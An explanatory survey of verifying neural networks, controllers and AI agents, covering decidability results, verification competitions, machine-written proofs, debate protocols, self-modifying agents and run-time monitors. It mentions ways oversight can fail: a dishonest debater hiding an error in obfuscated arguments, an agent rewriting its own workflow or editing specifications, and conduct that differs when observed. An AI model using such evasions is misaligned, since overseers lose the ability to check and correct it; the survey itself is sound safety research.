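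In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given encoder, which reads a text once and returns a verdict, accepts at least one text. If "accept" means that the output is bad, this is the search for a violation. They prove that no algorithm can answer the question for all encoders that compute with unlimited precision and attend only to the highest-scoring positions. The proof translates an undecidable tiling problem into an encoder that accepts a text if the text lists tiles that fit together. The question about encoders remains undecidable even if the precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

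Two restrictions make it decidable:

- **A maximum length.** A verifier can try every text up to the limit. The problem is NP-complete if one measures its size by the limit itself, and NEXP-complete if one measures it by the number of digits needed to write the limit down. (A limit of a million tokens takes only 20 binary digits.)
- **A fixed number of bits.** With b bits the encoder can distinguish only 2ᵇ values, so the numbers that mark positions in the text eventually repeat. For encoders whose position markers repeat regularly, the problem is in NEXP. If designers may choose the markers freely, it is NEXP-hard.

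*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines another simplified model, in which each position attends to exactly one other position, the leftmost or rightmost of those with the highest score. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete.

The proof uses texts in which a binary number precedes each symbol. With four digits, the text reads 0000, a symbol, 0001, another symbol, and so on up to 1111. The transformer can use attention to check that each number is one higher than the last and that neighbouring symbols fit together. N digits are enough to number 2ᴺ memory cells, so a text can record step by step what a computer does with that many cells. A fairly small transformer can check such a record and accept it only if the computation finishes. The shortest text it accepts can therefore be about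 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols long, which is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols for N = 10.

This does not contradict the NEXP result for fixed numbers of bits, because the two models use different forms of attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that their results carry over to fixed precision if the order of the additions is also fixed.

Neither paper shows that a deployed language model is impossible to verify. As Agarwal notes, such models have a fixed context window and finite precision, so a single pass has only finitely many possible inputs. They also spread their attention over many positions instead of picking one, and the texts in the hardness proofs are far too long for any context window. The length limit helps only in principle, because there are still far too many texts to try. Sälzer and colleagues note that their results do not directly apply to existing verification methods for transformers,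 because those methods are incomplete. An incomplete method can still succeed on a particular model.

So far, that has worked only for small transformers. The two vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers replaced a standard operation with a simpler one, and the models classify only about 60% of images correctly. The proofs allow each pixel value to change by 1/255. Another task mixes vision transformers with other image generators. Its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. The best tools solved 20 of its 21 instances. The largest transformer they handled has at most 68 million parameters and may have fewer. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the larger of the first two vision transformers.

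## Networks and agents that run in a loop

Many times a second, a controller reads its sensors, runs its network to compute a command, and acts. An AI agent calls its language model in a similar loop. Each pass always ends, but safety can still be undecidable for the loop as a whole, because every computation is a loop around a step that always ends. A processor, for example, always finishes each instruction, and the halting problem is the question of whether the sequence of instructions ever stops.

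A loop can simulate any program if nothing limits the number of repetitions and its state can hold unlimited information. A neural network can meet the second condition even if it passes only a few real numbers from one round to the next, because a real number has infinitely many digits. Two such numbers can hold the entire memory of a Turing machine.

### A Turing machine in four numbers

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks of width 4, which have at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Each network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four such numbers, which become its next input. For every Turing machine, they construct such a network that reproduces the machine's run exactly when applied repeatedly, with the number of repetitions proportional to the machine's running time.

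The network stores a string of bits as one number in base 4. Bit 0 becomes the digit 1, and bit 1 becomes the digit 3. The string "10" therefore becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. With x = 13/16, the network can work on the string as follows:

1. To read the first bit, it computes clip(4x − 2, 0, 1), which replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Here 4x − 2 is 5/4, so the result is 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough, because clip(z, 0, 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).
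2. To remove this bit, it computes 4x − 3 = 1/4, which encodes the remaining string "0". If the first bit is 0, it subtracts 1 instead of 3.
3. To put a bit in front, it adds the bit's digit to x and divides by 4. Putting the 1 back gives (3 + 1/4)/4 = 13/16.

With the digits 1 and 3, strings that start with 0 give numbers between 1/4 and 1/2, and strings that start with 1 give numbers between 3/4 and 1. The clip function can rise gradually from 0 to 1 in the gap between them. Ordinary binary would not work because it leaves no such gap. Numbers just below 1/2 start with the bit 0, while 1/2 itself starts with 1, so the result of reading the first bit would have to jump at 1/2, which the output of a ReLU network cannot do.

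One number holds the part of the tape to the left of the machine's head, with the nearest cell first. A second number holds the machine's state, followed by the tape from the head onwards. The third number is working space. Suppose the left part is "0", the right part is "10", and the machine replaces the 1 with a 0 and moves right. Ignoring the digits for the state, the network removes the 1 from the right part, which leaves 1/4. It then puts a 0 in front of the left part, changing it from 1/4 to 5/16, the code for "00".

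Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used the same digits in 1991 to simulate Turing machines with neural networks, and a 2025 construction needed a width of only 3. Since some Turing machines can run any program, a single fixed network can too, with the program encoded in its starting numbers.

### Inputs that encode nothing

Verifiers check whole regions of inputs, such as all sensor readings within a given range. These regions are convex, which means that they contain every point on the straight line between any two of their points. But between any two valid encodings, there are numbers that encode no string of bits. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which is not a valid encoding because its first digit is 0. Almost every point in a convex starting region also encodes no string of bits.

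The earlier constructions do not determine what the network does at such a point. The network might reach the bad outputs even though the Turing machine never halts, and the verifier's answer would then not show whether the machine halts. The first proof that verifying a single pass is NP-complete had the same problem with fractions.

The network cannot repair the input by mapping it to a valid encoding. A ReLU network is continuous, so it maps a connected region to a connected region, and the only connected sets of valid encodings are single points. A network that always produced a valid encoding would therefore produce the same one for every input.

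Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth number as a flag, which starts at 0. Before each simulated step, the network checks the leading digits of both parts of the tape. If a digit is neither 1 nor 3, the flag becomes positive and can never decrease afterwards. For the starting value 1/8, the flag rises to 1/2 in the first round. The bad region contains only points whose flag is 0, so no run from 1/8 can count as a violation. The network checks each digit just before the simulation reads it, so it never needs to check all the digits of a number at once.

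### What a limit on steps changes

The verification question is whether the network can get from some point in the starting region to the bad region. Bournez and colleagues show that the answer's cost depends on the limit T on the number of repetitions:

| Limit on repetitions | Reachability for networks of width 4 |
|---|---|
| T, written in unary | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
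| None | Undecidable |

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so it matters how a limit of T steps is written. Unary notation writes T as T strokes. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes about 1.6 billion steps in a year. In unary, this limit takes up 1.6 billion symbols, and simulating every step takes time polynomial in the length of the input. If the limit is written in binary, it has only 31 digits, and the same simulation takes time exponential in that length, although the amount of work is identical.

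The binary result implies that no algorithm can answer every question of the form "is this loop safe for T steps?" in time polynomial in the number of digits of T, because NP is known to be smaller than NEXP. A particular loop may still have a short proof, as the braking robot does.

The flag is essential for the first two rows, where the verifier must search a region for a suitable input. The undecidability proof starts from a single valid encoding, so it would work without the flag.

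Narrow networks can therefore still be hard to verify. Checking even a single pass through a network of width 4 is NP-complete, the same result Sälzer and Lange found for networks with one hidden layer. Networks of width 1 can be verified in polynomial time, and width 2 is an open problem. In all three rows, estimating the lowest output to within any error below 1/4 is as hard as the exact problem.

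### What the theorem leaves open

The construction needs exact arithmetic. Each time the network removes a bit, it multiplies the number, and any error in it, by 4. The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so an error of 2⁻⁵³ grows to 1/2 after 26 removals. On an ordinary computer, the network could no longer read the tape correctly after about 26 cells.

Finite precision also removes the undecidability. Four 64-bit numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations of values, so the loop has finitely many states, though far too many for a verifier to list.

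Bournez and colleagues claim nothing about noise either. Their network simulates the Turing machine only when it starts from an exact encoding. It cannot round a disturbed number back to the nearest valid one, because valid encodings lie arbitrarily close together.

They also chose the weights by hand, and nothing suggests that training would produce similar ones. The network quadruples small deviations, which a good controller usually reduces. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the NEXP and undecidable cases disappear for networks that never increase the distance between two points.

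### Neural controllers in physical systems

For a real controller, the loop also includes the machine it steers. The network reads the state at fixed intervals. Between readings, its command stays fixed while the machine moves according to differential equations. Verifiers compute sets that enclose the reachable states step by step, as they do for other continuous systems. At each reading, they also bound the commands the network can give for any state in the current set.

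This extra step can make the over-approximation grow much faster. Suppose a robot starts up to 1 metre to either side of the middle of an aisle, and in each step its network moves it halfway back to the middle. After ten steps, the robot is within a millimetre of the middle. A verifier that doesn't track which correction belongs to which position uses only their separate ranges, −1 to 1 metre for the position and −0.5 to 0.5 metres for the correction. It therefore computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 metres for the next position. After ten steps, the computed range extends almost 58 metres to either side.

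The remedy is to bound the command as a function of the position. If the verifier can bound the correction to within 1 cm of half the distance, its computed range of positions shrinks to about 2 cm on either side and stays there. CROWN-Reach, a verifier built on α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of this kind with polynomial approximations of the machine's motion. If the bounds are still too loose, tools split the starting region.

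A fifth ARCH-COMP report for 2026, by Samuel Sasaki, Althoff and colleagues, covers neural controllers. Four tools took part, and the table shows some results for three of them, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach.

| System | State variables | Horizon | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all three in 0.5 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by CORA (33 s) and CROWN-Reach (3,466 s) |
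| Aeroplane staying level and on course | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Violation found by all three in 1.9 to 6.8 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved by CROWN-Reach (135 s) and CORA (412 s) |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved by all three in 2.3 to 22 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved only by CORA (227 s), for a smaller starting region |
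| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No answer |

CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting region into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its size. For the cart-pole system, CORA reduced each range to 40% of its size, which leaves less than 3% of the original region. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the errors can build up over 500 control steps.

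The results are more encouraging for the robot that avoids an obstacle. Its two controllers have the same architecture, but the designers trained the first on single points and the second on sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

In the docking problem, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows too large to be useful. The report attributes this to the nonlinear speed limit. A thin safety margin probably contributes, because the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396 in the model's units, while the limit at the closest starting distance is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property with the range of starting velocities halved.

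One problem uses nine networks that give vertical advice in the style of ACAS X. The pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. For some of the advice, the specification lets the pilot choose between several accelerations, but the tools checked only one at a time. If the pilot always picks the middle value, the aircraft stay far enough apart at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but not at 25.5 or 28.5. If the pilot always picks the worst value, they stay far enough apart only at 19.5. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near-collision.

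The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of at intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three proved that the controller meets its specification, while immrax found a violation. All four analyzed the same network, so the proof depends on how often the network runs.

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) still reported better verification results than the year before. But in 2026 the tools were tested on the same 12 problems as in 2025 and solved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach solved some of them several times faster.

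### When an agent is a finite system

A language model with a fixed context window and finite precision has finitely many states, even when it runs in a loop that stores nothing else. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits, and whose window may grow with the length of the input, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to the window. If the window can always grow, the system can carry out any computation. *Position* (2026) accordingly argues that the Turing completeness of transformers relies heavily on context management, which is how software selects the text the model receives next.

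A finite system can still have too many states to check one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens has 10^5,000,000 possible contexts. A step counter helps more than a finite window, because a verifier can run a deterministic agent on a given input until the counter stops it. But the verifier cannot predict what the agent's tools will return. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and each can return any of 1,000 results, there are 10^150 possible runs.

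Tools also add to the agent's state. If an agent can write notes to a file and read them later, the file is part of its memory, and clearing the context window between tasks does not erase the file. A gigabyte of notes adds eight billion bits. If the agent can also rent storage without limit, it is no longer a finite system, and the undecidability that Franco and Gershenson proved can apply again. A designer who wants a finite agent therefore has to limit how much the agent can write and later read, including what it stores on other people's computers.

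### What researchers have proved about agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan as a whole. It also finds no approach that is sound, complete and scalable while preserving the meaning of the requirements and keeping the agent useful. Most formal work proves properties of the software around the model without restricting what the model can output.

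Many developers build an agent as a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls and requests for human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from code written with four common frameworks and checks it. Suppose an agent that answers customers' emails must get a person's approval before it issues a refund. The verifier deletes the approval nodes and searches the remaining graph from the start. If it can reach the refund tool, the path it found is a counterexample. If it cannot, no output of the model can lead to a refund without an earlier approval.

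That check would still pass if the workflow looped back after one approved refund and issued another without a new approval. To rule this out, the developer can write a rule that approval must occur between any two refunds. Agentproof turns the rule into an automaton and searches the automaton combined with the graph, much as a model checker does.

The search takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had built themselves. It found structural defects, such as steps that lead nowhere, in 27% of them, and a missing human approval in 55%. They point out that these figures do not measure how common such defects are in real products. The proof no longer holds if the agent changes its own workflow while running, and it cannot show that the person who approves a refund has read the request.

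*Agentproof* looks for developers' mistakes. *Lean4Agent* (2026) argues that structural checks on workflows have limited value, because advanced language models rarely make structural mistakes and such checks guarantee little about whether the steps make sense. That criticism is fair for a tool meant to judge the quality of an agent's work, but a ban on unapproved refunds has to hold even when the model behaves badly.

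Two other projects use the proof assistant Lean to verify parts of an agent's software:

- **Permissions.** *Agenra* (2026) verifies the core of a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, including permits that work only once. Some of the proofs cover the functions that actually run, while others cover separate models of them. The proofs take the descriptions of the tools on trust. If a tool that claims only to read a file also sends it elsewhere, they do not cover the leak.
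- **Memory.** *PerMIT* (2026) protects the memory that an agent keeps between sessions against manipulation. Lean has checked its main integrity theorems for any strategy of the agent and for independently chosen attacks, but only for a program with a single user. The protocol for sharing memory across a community and the bounds on probabilities have no machine-checked proofs.

The language model itself can be part of the verified system if its task is small enough. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for tasks modelled as Markov decision processes. The verifier prompts the language model with the current state to get an action, then adds every state that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none is left. The result is a Markov chain, and the model checker Storm calculates the exact probability that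 it violates the requirement.

For the warehouse with 160,000 combinations of positions, this would take up to 160,000 queries, or about 44 hours at one per second. The method requires the model to always give the same answer in the same state, which the experimenters ensured by fixing its random seed. The model must also decide from the current state alone. Most agents remember earlier steps, so each possible history would count as a separate state. A new version of the model or a new wording of the prompt can change any of the answers, so the verifier would have to repeat all the queries.

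## Proofs supplied with the system

The methods described so far require the verifier to find a proof. The builder of a system usually has a better idea of why it should be safe, and can supply a proof with it. The verifier then only has to check the proof, which is far easier than finding one.

### Proof-carrying code

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker goes through the list once, whereas someone looking for the proof has to choose every step, and with 50 possibilities at each of 40 steps there are about 9 × 10⁶⁷ sequences. Checking always ends, even for types of programs whose safety is undecidable.

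Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), used this difference to let a computer run programs from sources it has no reason to trust. For the warehouse robot, the method would work like this:

1. The owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may issue a move command only after it has checked the five relevant cells.
2. A supplier sends a control program together with a proof that the program obeys the policy.
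3. The owner's computer works out from the program's text exactly which statement needs a proof. A proof about some other program, or of a weaker claim, is therefore useless.
4. A small checker tests the proof, and the robot runs the program only if the proof passes.

The owner needs no cryptography or outside expert. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the policy.

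The owner has to trust the checker and the software that works out the statement to be proved. In one commercial implementation, that software had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it could have led the checker to accept a proof of the wrong statement.

### Safe systems without short proofs

Some safe systems probably have no safety proof short enough to write down. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so deciding whether a network is safe is coNP-complete. If every safe network had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, network safety would be in NP by definition. Every problem in coNP reduces to network safety, so NP and coNP would then be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

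Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, although nobody has proved it. If they do differ, the shortest proofs for some safe networks grow faster than any polynomial, whatever proof system the checker accepts, and no prover can find shorter ones.

For some problems, the choice of proof system still affects how long the proof must be. For example, eleven robots cannot each have their own charging bay if there are only ten bays. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution, the basic rule behind most SAT solvers, needs proofs of such statements that grow exponentially with the number of robots. Proof systems that can add inequalities have short proofs of the same statements.

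A customer who insists on a proof will reject a system that lacks one, even if it is safe. The builder therefore has to choose a design that has a short proof, and this includes choosing the training method, as the two controllers of the obstacle-avoiding robot showed.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. Its designers chose a structure that would make a proof manageable. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives these figures for the original project:

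- The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.
- The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. It left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code.
- The proof ran to 200,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C.
- Design, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years, including research on new tools.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the proof alone took about 20 person-years. According to Lin's blog summary of the project's 2009 paper, 80% of the work of connecting the specification to the code went into showing that every operation preserves the invariants.

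The 2009 proof of seL4 established that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that the machine code correctly implements the C code, that the kernel enforces access rights, and that information does not flow between programs that should be isolated. With the machine code proof, users no longer have to trust the compiler and linker, though seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* limits this to some processor architectures. The proofs still assume that the remaining assembly code is correct and that the hardware works as specified.

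If the warehouse robot's route planner and its safety rule run as separate programs on seL4, this isolation prevents a faulty planner from overwriting the rule. The kernel proof doesn't show that the rule itself is correct.

Some evidence also suggests that such proofs prevent real errors. The seL4 project cites a study that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. The researchers tested CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, for about six CPU-years, and its development version of early 2011 was the only compiler in which they found no case of wrong code.

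### Proofs written by language models

Twenty person-years is too much for most projects, and language models have begun to do this work. According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a model that produces verified software has to supply the program, its specification and the proof. Most benchmarks test only the proof.

Success rates on these benchmarks have risen quickly. VERINA has 189 programming tasks for the proof assistant Lean, and in its original evaluation in 2025 the best model proved 4.9% of them at the first attempt. NTP4VC has 600 statements from the verification of industrial software. In a study published in 2026, specialised provers proved at most 3% of them, even with eight attempts at each. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system settled all 189 VERINA tasks and 597 of the NTP4VC statements, nine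 of which it proved false.

The system uses an ordinary commercial model without extra training. An agent splits a proof into lemmas and passes them to other agents, using more than 300 agents for the hardest proofs. The agents cannot change the statement to be proved, and a separate program rejects any proof that leaves a gap or adds a forbidden axiom. Without these checks, the system could accept a proof of something easier.

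Ganguly and colleagues also built a harder test. They had a model write programs in Rust, translated them into Lean, and had another agent write specifications. Such proofs have to deal with details like integer overflow. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that spelled out a program's full contract. A model wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

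Older and smaller models do worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on local hardware, that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems.

Other projects have gone beyond benchmarks. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel and share memory. A coding agent reproved them all in about 380 hours of model time. It proved 79.2% of them on the first attempt, and the slowest took 4.7 hours. Human experts had already worked out which lemmas to prove and in what order, which gave the agent a great advantage. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, although most of this material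 already existed for another proof assistant.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that a model wrote a proof that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs that terminate. The proof took about 96 hours and 7,800 lines. The model had human guidance and used as a template an existing proof of a related stage, which had taken experts several months. It also found a counterexample showing that the template's method for programs that run forever would not carry over.

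The largest case is xv6, a small teaching operating system that was not designed for verification. For *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) directed AI agents that wrote the proof in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

| | seL4, original project | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
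| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by simple tools |
| Effort | about 25 person-years in all | 102 days |
| Level of the proof | C, later also machine code | machine code, including the boot code |

The two efforts are not directly comparable, because the seL4 team had to invent much of its method, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on Iris and on an official model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also planned the proof in detail, and their prompts came to about three times the length of their paper. When they changed the kernel's source code, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. They doubt human engineers would want to do that after every change.

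The proof covers interrupts, power failures and eight processor cores running at once. It guarantees, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem is a safety property, so it also allows the system to print nothing. It doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official processor model. The bug in the model allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted, so a proof based on it would have been about a slightly different machine.

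In *SafeJIT* (2026), agents guided by one researcher wrote a program that runs JavaScript by translating it into machine code, along with the program's proof. The first version, including the proof, took about ten working days.

Machine-written proofs are safe to accept only if the definitions, specifications and software around them are also right. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs that check solvers' answers. Several mistakes got past the agents' own tests. One checker was proved correct, but the code that displayed its result could print the wrong verdict. Another accepted a false proof because its definitions were wrong. Independent reviews and tests with deliberately inserted errors caught these problems. People still had to trust the specifications, the compilers and the tools that stop agents from changing the specifications.

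Language models do not change the worst case, because a language model is a program and so cannot decide an undecidable problem or write a short proof where none exists. They help when a system has a proof of manageable length that is laborious to find, which is probably true of most software that people write. An operating system works because its programmers had reasons to think it would, and the proof spells those reasons out. A trained network does not come with such reasons, and none of these projects proved anything about a trained network.

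### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power asks a powerful but untrusted prover a series of random questions instead of reading a fixed text. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a verifier working in polynomial time can check any claim in PSPACE this way, with a tiny probability of error. This includes the claim that a ReLU network is safe, even if its safety has no short written proof.

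The method turns logic into arithmetic. Take a controller that reads n bits, and suppose a logical formula describes its unsafe inputs. Replace "not a" by 1 − a and "a and b" by a × b. The result is a polynomial g that equals 1 on every unsafe input and 0 on every safe one. The controller is safe if g adds up to 0 over all 2ⁿ inputs. The prover claims that it does, and the verifier tests the claim as follows, calculating modulo a prime number larger than 2ⁿ:

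1. The prover leaves the first bit open as a variable X, adds up g over all values of the other bits, and sends the resulting polynomial s(X).
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. It then picks a random number r, which need not be 0 or 1, and fixes the first variable at r.
3. The prover does the same for the second bit, and the new total must equal s(r). They continue until every variable has a value.
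4. The verifier computes g at these values and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

Suppose a controller with two input bits is unsafe only if both are 1, so that g = xy and the true total over all four inputs is 1. A lying prover claims 0. The correct polynomial, s(X) = X, would fail the verifier's check because s(0) + s(1) = 1, so the prover must send a different one, such as the constant 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover must now defend the claim that 5 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 0, and it sends the constant 0 again. If the verifier then picks 7, it computes g(5, 7) = 35, which is not 0, and rejects.

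A dishonest prover goes undetected only if a random number falls on a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. For 300 bits and degree 10, the chance that the prover goes undetected is at most 3,000 in 2³⁰⁰.

The verifier does little work, but an honest prover may have to sum g over 2³⁰⁰ inputs, which no machine can do. Later protocols keep the prover's work polynomial too, but they apply only to computations that take polynomial time. A supplier could use them, for instance, to prove that it ran a long simulation correctly.

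Human judgement causes a different problem. The verifier must evaluate g at numbers like 5 and 7, which is easy with a formula, but nobody can say whether a contract is fair if one of its bits is 5. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, such as a person whose judgement no formula describes.

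### Debate between two provers

A second prover avoids this problem. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi note in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that debate also covers exactly PSPACE, even when the computation consults a black box.

Suppose one system claims that a computation of 2³⁰⁰ steps ends with the answer "safe", and the other disagrees. The first system states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The second picks the half that it believes contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 300 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check. If the claim is true, the first system can win by honestly stating the memory's contents each time. If the claim is false, at least one half contains a mistake in every round, and an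 honest second system can pick that half.

This again requires too much of the honest debater, which would have to know what the memory contains after 2²⁹⁹ steps. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues need only polynomial work from the honest debater, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one system writes down every step of its reasoning and the other points to a faulty step. Checking a long contract in full might take 10,000 human judgements, but the judge has to make only a fixed number of them, regardless of the contract's length. The theorem applies to tasks that careful people could check in full if they had enough time, including when judges don't always give the same answer.

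In actual use, no person takes part, and the first system's answer counts as correct unless the second objects. Debate assumes that the two systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful, and Chen and colleagues question whether these assumptions are realistic.

A dishonest debater may also use what researchers call an obfuscated argument, splitting a false claim into many plausible steps so that its opponent knows one is wrong but can't tell which. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the honest side can carry out the whole computation itself. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each step is to be right. The protocol requires that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in these estimates.

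Chen and colleagues return to a single prover, for computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers is wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers. If more than 1% are wrong, 500 random checks have about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one error. In many safety questions, however, a small share of wrong answers can change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A random sample would probably miss a single comma, but an opponent who has found it can point to it.

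### Systems that build their own successors

An AI system might have to check a safety proof itself before it builds or becomes a new version. For some systems known to be safe, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will also be safe. But the system could reject any change for which it has no proof of safety. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe a difficulty with this plan.

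Suppose an autonomous system acts only if a formal system T proves the action safe, and the action it is evaluating is to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee what the successor will do, so it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe. The argument is that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the action will be safe. The second premise is the problem, because T would have to prove it about itself.

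Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules that out. It concerns any consistent T that can express ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. This follows from Gödel's result that no such system can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add the assumption "not φ" to T. The extended system can then prove that T does not prove φ.
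3. That is the same as proving that T together with "not φ" is consistent, so the extended system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the extended system must be inconsistent. T therefore proves φ.

So unless T has already proved an action safe, it cannot prove that a proof in T of that action's safety would be correct. The first system would have to prove each of the successor's future actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. The same difficulty applies to a system's trust in its own later decisions.

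The simplest way around this obstacle is to give the successor a weaker formal system. If T₁₀ includes the axiom that T₉ is sound, T₉ includes the axiom that T₈ is sound, and so on, then a system that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉. But the chain ends after ten generations, and each successor can prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a construction in which each generation reasons with an unspecified number κ and its successor with κ − 1. Because κ has no assigned value, the chain doesn't end.

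Other researchers have replaced certainty with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, up to an arbitrarily small error, but their proof does not provide an algorithm. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) provides one. The algorithm learns to give roughly the right weight to its own future probabilities, but it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

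Limiting the length of proofs also removes the obstacle in principle. T can prove "if T proves φ in at most a million symbols, then φ" by an exhaustive check of all proofs up to that length. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length limit, so this particular method is infeasible in practice.

The problem doesn't arise if a fixed rule blocks every unsafe move, as one does when the warehouse robot replaces its route planner. Also, Löb's theorem limits only what T can prove about itself. People who rely on a proof in Lean already assume that Lean is sound, and that assumption also lets them accept a successor that acts only on proofs checked by Lean.

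## Checks at run time and statistical bounds

Developers who lack a proof can still check the system while it runs. A monitor is a program that examines each action before it takes effect and blocks any that would break a rule, much as the output filter does with a model's answers. If monitoring is impossible too, developers can use tests to bound how often the system fails.

### What a monitor can enforce

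No algorithm can decide for every program M whether the parked robot will ever drive into an occupied cell, because the answer depends on whether M halts. A monitor between the controller and the motors can work without this answer because it checks only the run that occurs, whereas a verifier has to account for every run the controller could produce. The monitor compares each command with the current sensor readings and replaces any command that would move the robot into an occupied cell. It intervenes if M halts, however late, and not otherwise.

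Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what monitors can achieve if they only watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. They can enforce only safety properties, for these reasons:

- A monitor judges a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that compares runs, such as behaving the same with and without an observer.
- It does not know the future, so it cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that the run will turn out well.
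- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and no finite run violates a liveness property.

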